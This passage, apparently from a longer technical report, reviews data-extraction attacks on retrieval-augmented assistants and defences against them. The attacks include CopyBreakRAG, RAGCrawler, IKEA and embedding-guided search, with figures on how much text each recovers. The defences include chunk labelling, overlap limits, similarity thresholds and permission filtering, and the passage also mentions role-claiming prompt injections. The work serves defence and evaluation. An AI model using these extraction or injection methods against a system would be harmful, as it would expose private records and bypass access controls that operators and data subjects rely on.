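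Lyu and colleagues report the number of chunks recovered instead of the share. ALDEN, which estimates how common each topic is, had 250 queries against systems that returned three chunks per query, so it could obtain at most 750. When it searched for personal information, it collected 574 to 711 distinct chunks, depending on the documents and the language model. When it had no particular target, it collected 594 to 688 chunks of medical consultations, compared with 419 to 475 for the anchor method and 220 to 378 for CopyBreakRAG.

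ALDEN therefore wasted few queries, but the counts do not show how much of a knowledge base it could extract. The emails came from a collection of about 500,000. If the test system had indexed all of them, 711 chunks would be little more than 0.1% of the collection. Lyu and colleagues also report totals that include duplicates, some as high as 1,714. These totals cannot be plain counts of retrieved chunks, because the system could return only 750.

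Between 62% and 99.5% of ALDEN's targeted queries returned at least one item of personal information, such as a phone number or an email address, compared with at most 37.5% for any of the five older attacks. For an operator that holds personal data, this result matters more, because an attacker looking for such items can do a lot of harm while recovering only a small part of the knowledge base.

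### Attacks that ask ordinary questions

RAGCrawler sends ordinary-looking questions instead of asking for copies, so its results measure how many documents the system retrieves rather than how much text it reproduces. Yao and colleagues tested it with four language models on four collections, using 1,000 documents from each. After 1,000 queries, the systems had retrieved 66.8% of the documents on average. IKEA, the other method that sends ordinary-looking questions, reached 46.1%.

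The number of queries needed varied widely with the subject. RAGCrawler needed 568 to reach 70% of the medical consultations but 4,040 to reach 70% of the COVID-19 research. Operators also cannot assume that results with one embedding model will hold for another. When Yao and colleagues switched embedding models, coverage of the COVID-19 research after 1,000 queries rose from 49.4% to 76.5%, while coverage of the consultations fell by about eight percentage points.

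Yao and colleagues tested whether the collected answers were useful by building substitute assistants from them and asking the substitutes the test questions that came with three of the collections. The substitutes built from RAGCrawler's material answered 38% to 53% of the questions and declined the rest. Their answers were fairly close in meaning to the original assistant's, with similarity scores of 0.59 to 0.70, but used different words. A competitor could therefore copy part of a service this way without having its text.

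High coverage did not always produce a working substitute. IKEA covered 51.3% of one collection of scientific documents, but the assistant built from its answers could respond to fewer than 2% of the questions. Yao and colleagues suggest that the material IKEA extracted was concentrated in a few subjects.

### The same attack with different results

Yao and colleagues also tested CopyBreakRAG. Its coverage averaged only 9.6%, and it was zero on all four collections against GPT-4o-mini.

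Coşğun and colleagues later set up two systems to match theirs, with documents from the same collections, the same language model, the same family of embedding models and the same number of queries. The results were very different:

| Coverage after 1,000 queries | Yao and colleagues | Coşğun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CopyBreakRAG, COVID-19 research | 13.1% | 86.2% |
| CopyBreakRAG, scientific documents | 5.3% | 78.7% |
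| RAGCrawler, COVID-19 research | 49.4% | 73.4% |
| RAGCrawler, scientific documents | 66.1% | 84.1% |

The attacker's language model explains some of the gap. When a small open model wrote the queries, Yao and colleagues' own figures for CopyBreakRAG rose to 27.1% and 9.9%. The rest of the gap may come from different attack software, since Coşğun and colleagues used a version of CopyBreakRAG published by Di Maio and colleagues.

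The same team can get different results from one run to the next. In the first run by Coşğun and colleagues, CopyBreakRAG had recovered half of the passages on mixed subjects after 2,112 queries. When they repeated their tests to estimate costs, it stopped after 1,135 queries, having recovered 49.3% of them.

In each of the four papers that introduce an attack, the new attack outperformed most or all of the attacks it was compared with. Given the differences above, an older attack's low score in such a paper is weak evidence that the attack is harmless. Someone assessing a system should use the highest figure any team has obtained with each attack, not the average.

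### Six attacks under the same conditions

The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the team ran other people's attacks under common settings and had no new attack of its own to promote. They tested six attacks: Cohen and colleagues' embedding-guided search, CopyBreakRAG, IKEA, and three simple attacks that choose queries at random. Every attack except IKEA used the same command to request copies, so that differences in retrieval would come from the information part of the query.

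The documents were medical consultations, company emails, Harry Potter material and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. Qi and colleagues ran each attack without a defence and then with four defences: a filter that rejects suspicious queries, a similarity threshold, an instruction not to reveal private text, and an instruction to summarise. They also varied the embedding model and the language model. The average retrieval scores without a defence were as follows.

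| Attack | Retrieval score | With a rule against repeating similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-guided search | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Queries built to match the embeddings of random Wikipedia text | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| CopyBreakRAG | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Random strings of tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 12.4% |

For the last column, Qi and colleagues changed all six attacks so that each new query had to differ from the earlier ones. Every score rose, and the second attack overtook the first. An attacker could therefore do better than the published versions.

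Embedding-guided search comes first in the original ranking, but that result depends on knowing the target's embedding model. The search's queries are strings of tokens, not natural language, and a different model may embed them near chunks the attacker already has. When Qi and colleagues gave the attacker and the target different embedding models, the attack's retrieval score dropped sharply.

CopyBreakRAG and IKEA did about as well when the attacker's embedding model differed from the system's as when the two matched. Their queries are ordinary sentences, and different embedding models tend to rate the same ones as similar. But an employee who does not know the system's embedding model would gain much less from embedding-guided search than its 60.9% suggests.

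SNAPRAG, which is not in the benchmark, also uses embeddings, but it worked even when the target's models were unknown. One possible reason is that it alters real passages, while embedding-guided search builds its queries from scratch.

CopyBreakRAG's modest score may understate how useful it is to an attacker who wants one complete document. Its edge queries often retrieve chunks it already has, which lowers the score, but such an attacker may accept the duplicates.

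Attacks that include a command had higher repetition scores because their answers stayed close to the retrieved text, while IKEA, which uses no command, got paraphrases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini copied the text more faithfully than two smaller open models did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models being better at following instructions.

### From test collections to real documents

These knowledge bases were small. Jiang and colleagues used 100 chunks. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 documents from a COVID-19 collection of 171,000, after checking that the sample covered a similar range of meanings. At the rates in its five tests, SNAPRAG would need roughly 21,000 to 100,000 queries to recover half of a store of 100,000 chunks. This estimate is rough because a larger store produces fewer duplicates at first but has more subjects to find. Someone who wants a single policy does not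 need half the store, so a store's size protects one policy less than it protects the whole collection.

The texts were also mostly public, but Jiang and colleagues have good evidence that the models were not reciting their training data. Their software cut the documents at fixed lengths, often in the middle of a sentence, and the extracted chunks began and ended at those same points. A model reciting a novel from memory would be unlikely to stop there. The attacker's own model may still have benefited from training on the novel.

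Most of the language models tested were old or small by the standards of late 2026. Coşğun and colleagues attacked models with three to eight billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues' set included Llama 2, from 2023. How newer models would change the results is hard to predict. A model that follows instructions better may copy more accurately, as GPT-4o did in the benchmark, but one trained to refuse commands to copy text may copy nothing, as GPT-4o-mini did when Yao and colleagues tried CopyBreakRAG. The wording of the command may explain why the same model copied text in one study and not in the other, because Qi and colleagues found that some wordings led to far more refusals. Refusals help less against RAGCrawler, which asks normal questions and reached between 46.5% and 79.9% of the documents with GPT-4o-mini.

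All these figures come from test systems that the researchers built themselves. Lyu and colleagues print one answer from what they describe as a real clinic's system, with the names and diagnosis replaced by placeholders, but one answer is not enough to estimate how much an attacker could recover from that system. A deployed assistant may be easier to attack than a test system, for example if it returns more text per query, or harder, for example if it suspends accounts that send hundreds of questions.

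The figures say least about the recovery of whole documents. Unless each document fits into one chunk, a high chunk recovery rate can leave most of them incomplete. Suppose a document has ten chunks and the attacker's chance of getting each one is independent of the others. The chance of getting all ten is then the recovery rate multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chunk recovery rate | Chance of a complete ten-chunk document |
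|---|---|
| 61% | 0.7% |
| 78% | 8% |
| 96.9% | 73% |

The chances are not really independent, because an attack that follows the text tends to find neighbouring chunks together. It would therefore complete more documents than this and leave others untouched. An attacker who wants a particular document can also use every query to look for its missing chunks. A document with one chunk missing may still reveal what the firm wanted to protect. For example, an employee who has chunks 1, 3 and 4 of the redundancy procedure already knows the deadline for an appeal and who decides it.

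## Cutting and labelling chunks

When a firm indexes a document, it chooses how long the chunks are, how much they overlap and which permission label each one carries. These are some of its most important security decisions, because a mistake can put restricted text into a chunk that every employee may read. The permission check made when someone asks the assistant a question will then let that text through.

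### How many chunks a document produces

Suppose that a document has D tokens, that each chunk holds L tokens, and that each chunk after the first begins by repeating the last O tokens of the one before. The first chunk covers L tokens of the document, and every later chunk adds only L − O new ones. The total is therefore

number of chunks = (D − O) ÷ (L − O), rounded up

A manual of 10,000 tokens, split into chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 128, produces 26 chunks (9,872 ÷ 384 = 25.7, rounded up). Without overlap, it would produce 20. A document shorter than one chunk produces a single chunk.

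Microsoft's chunk counts for the NASA e-book about the Earth at night closely match the formula. Without overlap, the e-book yields 85 chunks of 2,000 characters, so it has about 170,000 characters.

| Maximum chunk length (characters) | Overlap | Chunks by the formula | Chunks Microsoft counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 170 | 172 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 213 | 216 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 113 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
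| 5,000 | 500 | 38 | 38 |

The small differences probably arise because Microsoft's software avoids cutting through sentences, so many chunks fall a little short of the maximum.

*Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) explains that overlap makes a search more likely to find an answer that lies across a cut. But overlap also repeats text in the index, and the firm has to label every copy correctly. With chunks of length L and an overlap of O, the index of a long document holds about L ÷ (L − O) times as much text as the document. That is a third more with chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 128, and twice as much if the overlap is half the chunk.

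### Overlap across a permission boundary

Suppose the firm cuts its redundancy procedure into the four chunks shown earlier and restricts chunk 3, about appeals, to managers. Staff can still read chunk 2, which ends with "the employee's own marks", and chunk 4, which begins with "appeal to the personnel director". Those nine words also make up more than half of chunk 3's 17, and staff can learn from them that there is an appeal and who hears it. Only the five-day deadline stays hidden. Even a permission check that works perfectly would release the nine words, because staff are allowed to read the chunks that repeat them.

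In general, a restricted chunk between two readable ones shares O tokens with each of them, so

share of the restricted chunk that is readable = 2O ÷ L, up to a maximum of 100%

The share reaches 100% once the overlap is half the chunk. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference page gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, the most the service allows. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations* gives 1,024 and 256. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, has listed 1,024 and 200 as the defaults of its sentence splitter, although the example in its *Node Parser Usage Pattern* sets the overlap to 20.

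| Setting | Chunk length (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Readable share of a restricted chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 800 | 400 | 100% |
| Google Cloud, default | 1,024 | 256 | 50% |
| Microsoft, suggested start | 512 | 128 | 50% |
| LlamaIndex, splitter default | 1,024 | 200 | 39% |
| LlamaIndex, example in its guide | 1,024 | 20 | 4% |

These shares apply only where a firm labels each chunk separately, and the 100% figure would matter to a firm that did so with the same chunk lengths. OpenAI's vector stores attach attributes to whole files, and a firm could use those attributes as labels.

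Shortening the chunks without shortening the overlap makes the leak worse. With an overlap of 200 tokens, the readable share of a single restricted chunk rises from 39% to 78% when the chunk length falls from 1,024 tokens to 512. A longer restricted passage leaks a smaller share because only its two ends overlap readable chunks. For example, five consecutive restricted chunks of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 128, cover 2,048 tokens, of which 256 (12.5%) are readable.

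However, the average share of a chunk that is readable is a poor guide to whether a single fact is exposed. A salary takes up a few tokens, which may lie inside or outside the overlap. If half of the chunk is readable and the salary is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the firm has about an even chance of exposing the full figure.

The formula gives a maximum, since splitting software may repeat less text than the setting allows. Jiang and colleagues note that the overlap can be shorter when the software keeps sentences whole, and Microsoft warns that too large a setting can produce no overlap. Someone checking a system should therefore measure the overlap in the stored chunks instead of relying on the configuration.

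Mixed chunks can also arise when each document has only one permission. In one test, Qi and colleagues joined separate medical consultations and emails end to end before cutting them into fixed-length chunks. This is harmless in an experiment, but a firm that did the same could put the end of one employee's file and the start of another's into one chunk.

### Dividing before cutting

The firm can avoid the problem by first dividing the document wherever the permission changes, then cutting each part into chunks separately. Chunks may overlap within a part but not across parts. Each chunk then contains text with only one permission and can take the label of its part.

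Cutting the restricted and unrestricted parts separately adds little to the size of the index. If the 10,000-token manual has a restricted passage of 1,000 tokens in the middle, cutting its three parts into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap gives 12, 3 and 12 chunks, or 27 in all, compared with 26 for the undivided manual. The search loses some context at the two boundaries, but only some users should be able to get a full answer to a question that needs text from both sides.

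Common tools can copy a document's permission label to its chunks. In LlamaIndex, the label can be stored in the document's metadata, which every chunk inherits. If the firm loads the whole manual as one document, every chunk receives the same label, so the restricted passage is either open to everyone or hidden with the rest of the manual. If the firm loads the three parts as separate documents, each chunk inherits the right label and chunks from different parts don't overlap. Uploading the parts as separate files would have the same effect in OpenAI's vector stores.

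The firm still has to find the boundaries between restricted and open text. Some tools can cut a document at its headings, which works if the permissions follow the headings. If a restricted sentence sits inside an open paragraph, a person or a classifier has to mark it first. If the software misses the sentence, the chunk containing it inherits an open label, and the permission check treats it as open.

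Where the firm cannot divide a document cleanly, it should label each mixed chunk so that only people allowed to read all of its text can receive it. If one sentence is for managers and another is for the legal department, only people in both groups should receive the chunk. This rule protects the restricted text but also withholds some open text. In the redundancy procedure, it would restrict chunk 4 as well as chunk 3, because both contain words about the appeal, and staff could no longer find out when payment follows. With 512-token chunks and a 128-token overlap, one restricted sentence in an overlap makes two chunks unavailable, which together cover 896 tokens.

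The firm has to give each chunk the strictest label of the original passages it contains, ignoring the labels of neighbouring chunks. In the personnel policy from the first section, sentences 3 and 4 are for managers, so chunks B and C are too. Chunk A shares sentence 2 with chunk B but contains nothing restricted, so it can stay open. If software restricted every chunk that shared words with a restricted one, it would restrict A because of B, and in a longer document the restriction would spread from chunk to chunk until it covered everything.

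### Summaries and added context

Many systems add text to a chunk or create new text from it, which can disclose restricted information even if the chunk was labelled correctly. For example, Microsoft suggests appending the document's title to chunks from the middle of a long document so that they keep their context. If the title is "Closure of the Leeds office", every open chunk that includes it discloses the closure.

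*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) describes several more elaborate methods, including contextual retrieval, in which the system adds information about the whole document to each chunk before indexing it. Suppose a language model reads the full personnel policy and writes a line to introduce chunk A: "From a policy on leave and redundancy pay, which managers may double." All staff may read the original text of chunk A, but the new line contains information restricted to managers.

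Another method, RAPTOR, arranges a long document as a tree, with summaries above the chunks they cover. A summary needs the strictest label of any text that went into it. Near the top of the tree, where a summary may cover the whole document, that label could exclude most users. The firm could instead generate a separate summary for each group, using only the text the group may read. The same solution works for contextual retrieval.

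Late chunking carries less risk. The embedding model reads a long stretch of the document before the software computes an embedding for each chunk, so each embedding reflects the surrounding text, but the chunk's words do not change. An open chunk may therefore match a question about a restricted passage next to it. An employee who sees only answers would learn little from this, since the model that writes them receives only the open chunk's text. Someone who could read the stored embeddings might learn more.

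### Retrieval that returns more than it matched

A system may also split each large "parent" chunk into small "child" chunks, compare the question with the children, and give the model the parent of any match. This combines the precision of small chunks with the context of large ones. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026), about an assistant for the Rubin Observatory, describes this design. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers it as hierarchical chunking in its Bedrock service.

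Suppose the parent is the whole personnel policy and each sentence is a child with its own correct label. A warehouse worker asks how much leave employees receive. The search matches sentence 1, which all staff may read, so it passes the permission check. The system then replaces sentence 1 with its parent, and the model also receives the sentences on managers' discretion.

Systems that add the chunks on either side of a match create the same risk. With a chunk size of 512 and an overlap of 128, the overlap exposes half of a restricted chunk, but adding adjacent chunks exposes all of it whenever a readable neighbour matches.

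A firm can prevent both leaks by building parents that never cross a permission boundary, as happens automatically if it first divides the document at those boundaries. Otherwise, each parent needs the strictest label of any text in it, and the system must check that label, or the label of each added neighbour, before passing the text to the model.

The labels also have to be stored where the software reads them. In Classmethod's *The story about metadata being stored in an unexpected format*, a developer using hierarchical chunking in Bedrock reports that their application could read metadata for some search results but not for others. In the others, the metadata field held the file's location and the parent chunk's text but not the custom attributes. The attributes may have been stored elsewhere, so this does not show that Bedrock loses labels. But an application that checked that field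 for a permission label would have found none, and would have needed a rule to withhold unlabelled text.

Every chunk of a query-only document has the same permission, so expansion does not leak text across a permission boundary. But it helps an attacker reconstruct the document, because each query can return a longer passage already in the right order.

### Overlap when all text has the same permission

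Overlap between chunks has mixed effects on the security of a query-only document. Jiang and colleagues' CopyBreakRAG uses the overlap to find neighbouring chunks, and the overlap also reveals their order. But in the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, fixed-length chunks with 20% overlap were the hardest format to extract from, for every attack they tried. Qi and colleagues took the 20% figure from Jiang and colleagues' set-up, so the amount of overlap does not explain the difference in results.

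They differ partly because the benchmark measured something else. Qi and colleagues compared three ways of storing medical consultations and company emails: as whole records, as chunks of fixed length, and as triplets, which are short statements such as "manager – may double – redundancy pay". Because these items differ greatly in length, counting leaked items would not have been a fair comparison. The researchers counted private facts instead, and divided by the amount of text that the system retrieved:

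score = distinct private facts retrieved ÷ all tokens retrieved, including repeats

Repeated text increases the denominator of this fraction but not the numerator. Suppose an attacker retrieves every chunk of the 10,000-token manual once. If the chunks are 512 tokens long and overlap by 20%, they total about 12,400 tokens. The attacker's score is then about a fifth lower than it would be without overlap, although the attacker has the whole manual.

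Overlap can also waste places in the search results. Berdyugina and colleagues point out that one query may return several chunks with much of the same text. This hinders an attacker trying to cover a large knowledge base more than it hinders one who wants a single document.

Qi and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the repetition that overlap creates and partly to the cutting itself, which breaks up the text. They did not test chunks without overlap, so the benchmark does not show how much each contributed. Overlap plausibly gives CopyBreakRAG an advantage, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure it because they did not vary the overlap either.

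The overlap in their tests was probably also shorter than they state. They give the chunk length as 1,500 words, the overlap as 300 words, and the length of the Harry Potter text as 124,141 words. But they also put that text at 31,000 tokens, and English text normally has more tokens than words. The figures fit if the "words" are characters. An overlap of 300 characters is about 50 words, which is still long enough to make an accidental match between two chunks unlikely.

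Operators should therefore set the overlap between chunks of a query-only document according to search quality. Adding more overlap to waste an attacker's queries would make the document easier to reassemble. Removing the overlap would take away the attacker's best evidence of the chunks' order, but the attacker could still guess at neighbouring passages.

To reduce repetition, Berdyugina and colleagues removed chunks that named exactly the same people, places, dates and other entities as another chunk. With chunks of 800 tokens and an overlap of 400, this shrank the index by about 27%, and the search still found almost as much of the relevant text. The method removed a larger share, about 36%, from an index of 400-token chunks with no overlap, so overlap was not the only source of repetition. The tests measured only the search, not the system's answers.

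### Why triplets leak more per token

In the benchmark, triplets leaked the most private information per token. A triplet keeps the fact and drops most of the words around it. Chunk B of the personnel policy takes 25 words to explain how redundancy pay works and that a manager may double it. The triplet "manager – may double – redundancy pay" reveals the secret part in five words. It omits the condition that a legal claim must look likely, but an employee negotiating a payment would still find it useful.

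Given this result, a limit on the amount of text would protect triplets less than prose, because each token in a triplet is more likely to contain a secret. An attacker does not necessarily obtain more facts from triplets in total, since the score depends on how much text the system retrieves.

Triplets preserve facts but not the original sentences, so they may suit a publisher protecting the wording of a reference work better than a personnel department protecting facts about employees. An attacker cannot recover the wording from the triplets, but the publisher loses that advantage if the system also keeps the source text and gives it to the model.

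### How many chunks to return

The number of chunks returned for each query, k, limits how much text one answer can reveal. Jiang and colleagues tested k values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a knowledge base of medical consultations, using 200 queries for each value. CopyBreakRAG recovered significantly more chunks as k increased, whether or not the attacker knew the subject.

Setting k to 1 would give the strongest protection, but Jiang and colleagues call that setting uncommon because it makes a RAG system much less effective. Answers often need more than one passage. For example, answering a question about how to appeal against redundancy and when payment follows requires both chunk 3 and chunk 4 of the procedure.

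One query can give the model at most about k × L tokens of source text, where k is the number of chunks retrieved and L is their length, so operators should consider the two together. Five chunks of 512 tokens come to 2,560, while three chunks of 1,024 come to 3,072, so the lower k exposes more text. If the system replaces each matching chunk with a parent chunk four times as long, three matches can bring in as much text as 12 small chunks.

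Re-ranking lets an operator search widely for good candidates without exposing all of them, because only the highest-ranked ones reach the model. In the original tests of IKEA, the attack that asks ordinary-looking questions, the system first found 16 candidates and then kept the best four, so an answer could repeat only those four.

### What a similarity threshold stops

Jiang and colleagues tested similarity thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on the Harry Potter text and found that higher thresholds greatly reduced how much CopyBreakRAG recovered. They still consider the attack effective at commonly used thresholds, because its queries resemble the text it is meant to extract.

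The benchmark shows how much the effect depends on the attack. These are the average retrieval scores, which measure how much of what an attack retrieves is new:

| Attack | Without a threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-guided search | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Queries built to match the embeddings of random Wikipedia text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreakRAG | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
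| Random strings of tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |

The threshold more than halved the score of embedding-guided search but barely affected CopyBreakRAG's. IKEA's score rose to the highest of the six, but perhaps only because the threshold removed more of its repeats than of its new finds, not because the attack obtained more text.

The pattern comes from differences in similarity scores. On medical consultations, queries from CopyBreakRAG and IKEA mostly scored around 0.4 against the chunks they retrieved, while queries from the two attacks at the top of the table scored around 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore excludes most of what those two attacks retrieve but lets through most of what CopyBreakRAG and IKEA retrieve. At 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing.

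Embedding-guided search gave similar results in tests on Chinese and Vietnamese medical texts, where its score fell from 51% to 29% and from 39.5% to 19.5% respectively. IKEA lost only about two percentage points in each language. But random strings of tokens, which had lost nearly half their score in the main tests, lost almost nothing. The researchers had switched to a multilingual embedding model for these texts. An operator should therefore not copy a threshold from a system that uses a different model or language.

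A strict threshold also removes text that honest users need. Qi and colleagues found that recall, the share of relevant material that the search finds, dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which limiting the distance between query and passage reduced copying but also made the answers worse. Their average ROUGE-L score, which here measures how closely they matched the expected answers, fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

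A similarity threshold may hurt honest users more than a capable attacker. An employee who asks "What happens if they let me go?" uses none of the procedure's vocabulary, so the question may score low against every chunk. An attacker who already holds chunk 3 can send its closing words, which will probably score high against chunk 4. Before choosing a threshold, an operator can check how real users' questions score against the chunks that answer them. If many useful chunks score around 0.4, any threshold that blocks CopyBreakRAG's queries will also leave many of those questions unanswered.

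## Where to check permission

A permission label has no effect until some part of the system compares it with the person asking. The similarity search does not make that comparison, so the best match may be a chunk that the user has no right to read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. For a user u, a question q and a similarity threshold θ, the system should use a document d only if

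relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where P is the firm's access policy. A system can apply the second condition before the similarity search, after the search but before the model receives any text, through an instruction to the model, or on the finished answer.

### One question at four checkpoints

Suppose the firm has split its personnel policy into two chunks. All staff may read the first, about leave and redundancy pay, but only managers may read the second, about doubling redundancy pay. A warehouse worker asks when a manager can double a redundancy payment. The managers' chunk is the best match, with a similarity of 0.84. The policy chunk open to all staff scores 0.66, and a chunk of the staff handbook about notice periods scores 0.52. The system returns two chunks per question.

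| Where the check takes place | Chunks the search returns | Chunks that reach the model | What keeps the secret from the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Open policy chunk, handbook chunk | Open policy chunk, handbook chunk | The managers' chunk is not a candidate |
| After the search | Managers' chunk, open policy chunk | Open policy chunk | Software discards the managers' chunk |
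| In the model's instructions | Managers' chunk, open policy chunk | Managers' chunk, open policy chunk | The model follows its instructions |
| On the finished answer | Managers' chunk, open policy chunk | Managers' chunk, open policy chunk | A filter recognises the secret in the answer |

With pre-filtering, the system first removes the chunks that the worker may not read, then compares the rest with the question. Namboothiri calls this order Authorization-First Retrieval. The handbook chunk takes the free place, and the model will probably reply that it can find only the standard redundancy pay rate.

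Post-filtering searches everything and then discards what the worker isn't allowed to read. The worker gets much the same answer, but the managers' chunk has already left the store. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates post-filtering the easiest common method to build and the weakest, because nothing else keeps the chunk from the model if the filter fails.

An operator who relies on instructions gives the model both chunks and tells it not to discuss the second with staff who are not managers. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its prompt, so their design removes restricted text before building the prompt. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that software outside the model should make permission decisions, and that these decisions should be deterministic, so that the same user and document always produce the same result. A model can still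 help people write and review the rules.

A filter on the finished answer runs after the model has used the restricted text, and it may miss a paraphrase. The worker can also reword the question and try again, as they can when the model is instructed to withhold restricted text. Rewording does not help against a filter that compares the worker's identity with a chunk's label.

### What the experiments counted

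Arceo and Narsing tested a permission filter on a system shared by three invented departments, each with 100 documents. They sent 300 questions from users in one department about another department's documents, and counted a leak whenever the search returned any chunk the user had no right to read. Without the filter, 98–100% of the questions caused leaks, and with it none did. Every question concerned restricted documents, so the rate without the filter does not estimate how often ordinary questions cause leaks.

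They also sent 90 prompt injections, which are messages worded to override a system's instructions, for instance by claiming a different role. Without the filter, 62–80% of these retrieved another department's text, and none did with it. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search, while the commercial model they used took three to seven seconds to answer.

In this experiment, Arceo and Narsing's software discarded unauthorised chunks after the search because their store, sqlite-vec, could not filter during it. The result therefore supports post-filtering, as long as the filter works and no request can avoid it, although Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence for moving the check into the database.

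Another result in the same survey seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Namboothiri, retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. According to the survey's appendix, "exposed" here means that the search retrieved unauthorised chunks, not that users saw them. The appendix also gives lower rates, 41.3% and 29.5%, for leaks that keyword matching found in the answers. All three rates fell to zero when the system checked permission first.

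The 86.1% measures how often such a system depends on its filter, not the filter's failure rate. The leaks in the answers are harder to explain, because if the filter had removed every unauthorised chunk before the model started writing, nothing should have leaked. The filter may have missed some chunks or acted too late, or the keywords may also have appeared in permitted text.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants (customers or departments that share a system). In the first, the application searched the embeddings, looked up permissions in a separate table and merged the results. In the second, a single database query both searched the embeddings and checked permissions. The first design leaked in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and the second in none.

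Those two leaks came from simulated bugs in the application's filter. The 0.2% rate therefore depends on which bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate, and a real application could leak far more or not at all. Finding no leaks in 1,000 queries also doesn't rule out rarer ones.

Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database that attaches an access rule to a table. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print instead uses an ordinary WHERE clause, which applies only to that query. If a developer leaves the clause out of another query, that query will retrieve every tenant's documents. A row-level rule would still apply, so it is the safer choice.

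### Filtering inside the database

Even a filter inside the database may run after the search. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) explains that pgvector, the extension Budigi and Sirigiri used, scans its index of embeddings first. PostgreSQL then fetches the matching rows and applies the query's conditions to them. This is post-filtering, but the application and the model still receive only permitted text, so a bug in the application's own code is less likely to release restricted text.

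The order still affects the quality of the answers. Suppose that a search fetches m candidates and that the user may read a share p of the store. If permission has nothing to do with relevance, then

readable candidates ≈ m × p

If a worker is allowed to read 2% of the store, the filter will keep only one candidate in 50, so the system would have to fetch about 250 chunks to end up with five readable ones. Questions about restricted subjects need even more, because the filter will discard most of the best matches.

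Arceo and Narsing measured this loss in their system, which fetched 25 candidates for a final list of five. They calculated how many of the right chunks remained after filtering.

| Chunks in the store | Share of the right chunks found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

No unauthorised text leaked at any store size, but at 50,000 chunks the search was almost useless. The figures match the formula's results for a user who can read only 20 chunks, whatever the store's size. With 1,000 chunks, 25 × 20 ÷ 1,000 gives 0.5 readable candidates, a tenth of the five needed. A user with access to half the store would lose far fewer results.

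Arceo and Narsing include pgvector among the stores they recommend for filtering during the search, which conflicts with the account of pgvector as filtering afterward. An operator can find out which is true of a particular system by querying it as a user with very few permissions and counting how many relevant chunks it returns out of those the user can read.

Filtering during the search is difficult because large stores search a graph, in which each embedding has links to similar ones, instead of comparing the question with every chunk. The search follows these links towards the best match. If it ignores every restricted chunk, it may lose the only path to a permitted one. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes two remedies. Filtered-DiskANN adds links between chunks with matching labels, while ACORN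 gives each chunk more links so that enough remain after filtering.

### Separate indexes

A firm can also give each group of users its own index. Searches then need no permission filter, so a filter bug cannot release another group's documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as the strongest form of isolation.

Its main drawback is duplication. Han and colleagues point out that the firm has to store a chunk once for each role that may read it, so a staff handbook of 1,000 chunks that 20 roles may read would become 20,000 stored chunks. They found that separate indexes suit users who may read a small part of the store, while a shared index with post-filtering is more efficient for those who may read most of it. This fits the formula above, since the filter removes few candidates for a user with wide permissions.

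OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, included weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in its 2025 list for language models. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to outside tools, cites OWASP's warning that a shared index can leak if it combines data with different access restrictions. It also cites Amazon's advice to use separate indexes or namespace filters, which confine each search to one tenant's part of the store.

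*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines these methods in its main example, an insurance company whose claims officers may see only the claims assigned to them. The system filters documents by label during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive class of documents in a separate part of the store. The second check takes little extra work and catches some of the first check's failures, but not those caused by a wrong label that both checks rely on.

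Some recent schemes build the access policy into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes one, Trans-RAG, that transforms embeddings differently for each policy. A question then matches only chunks that share its policy, so the search relies less on labels. As the paper's title suggests, keeping groups apart in a search is different from keeping their text secret.

### Letting a model decide who may read what

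Someone has to classify each document and keep its permission label up to date. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that work by having a language model judge each request from a written description of the user's role. ARBITER checks the question before retrieval and the answer afterwards, and adds the role to the search query so that suitable documents are more likely to match.

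The test documents were 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each labelled with the types of character that may use it. Lorenzo and colleagues prepared 389 questions, 261 that the system should block and 128 that it should allow. They compared ARBITER with a static filter that looked for the user's role in the spell's label. The error counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for the model that worked best with ARBITER.

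| Result | ARBITER | Static filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| Forbidden questions that got through, out of 261 | About 24 | About 5 |
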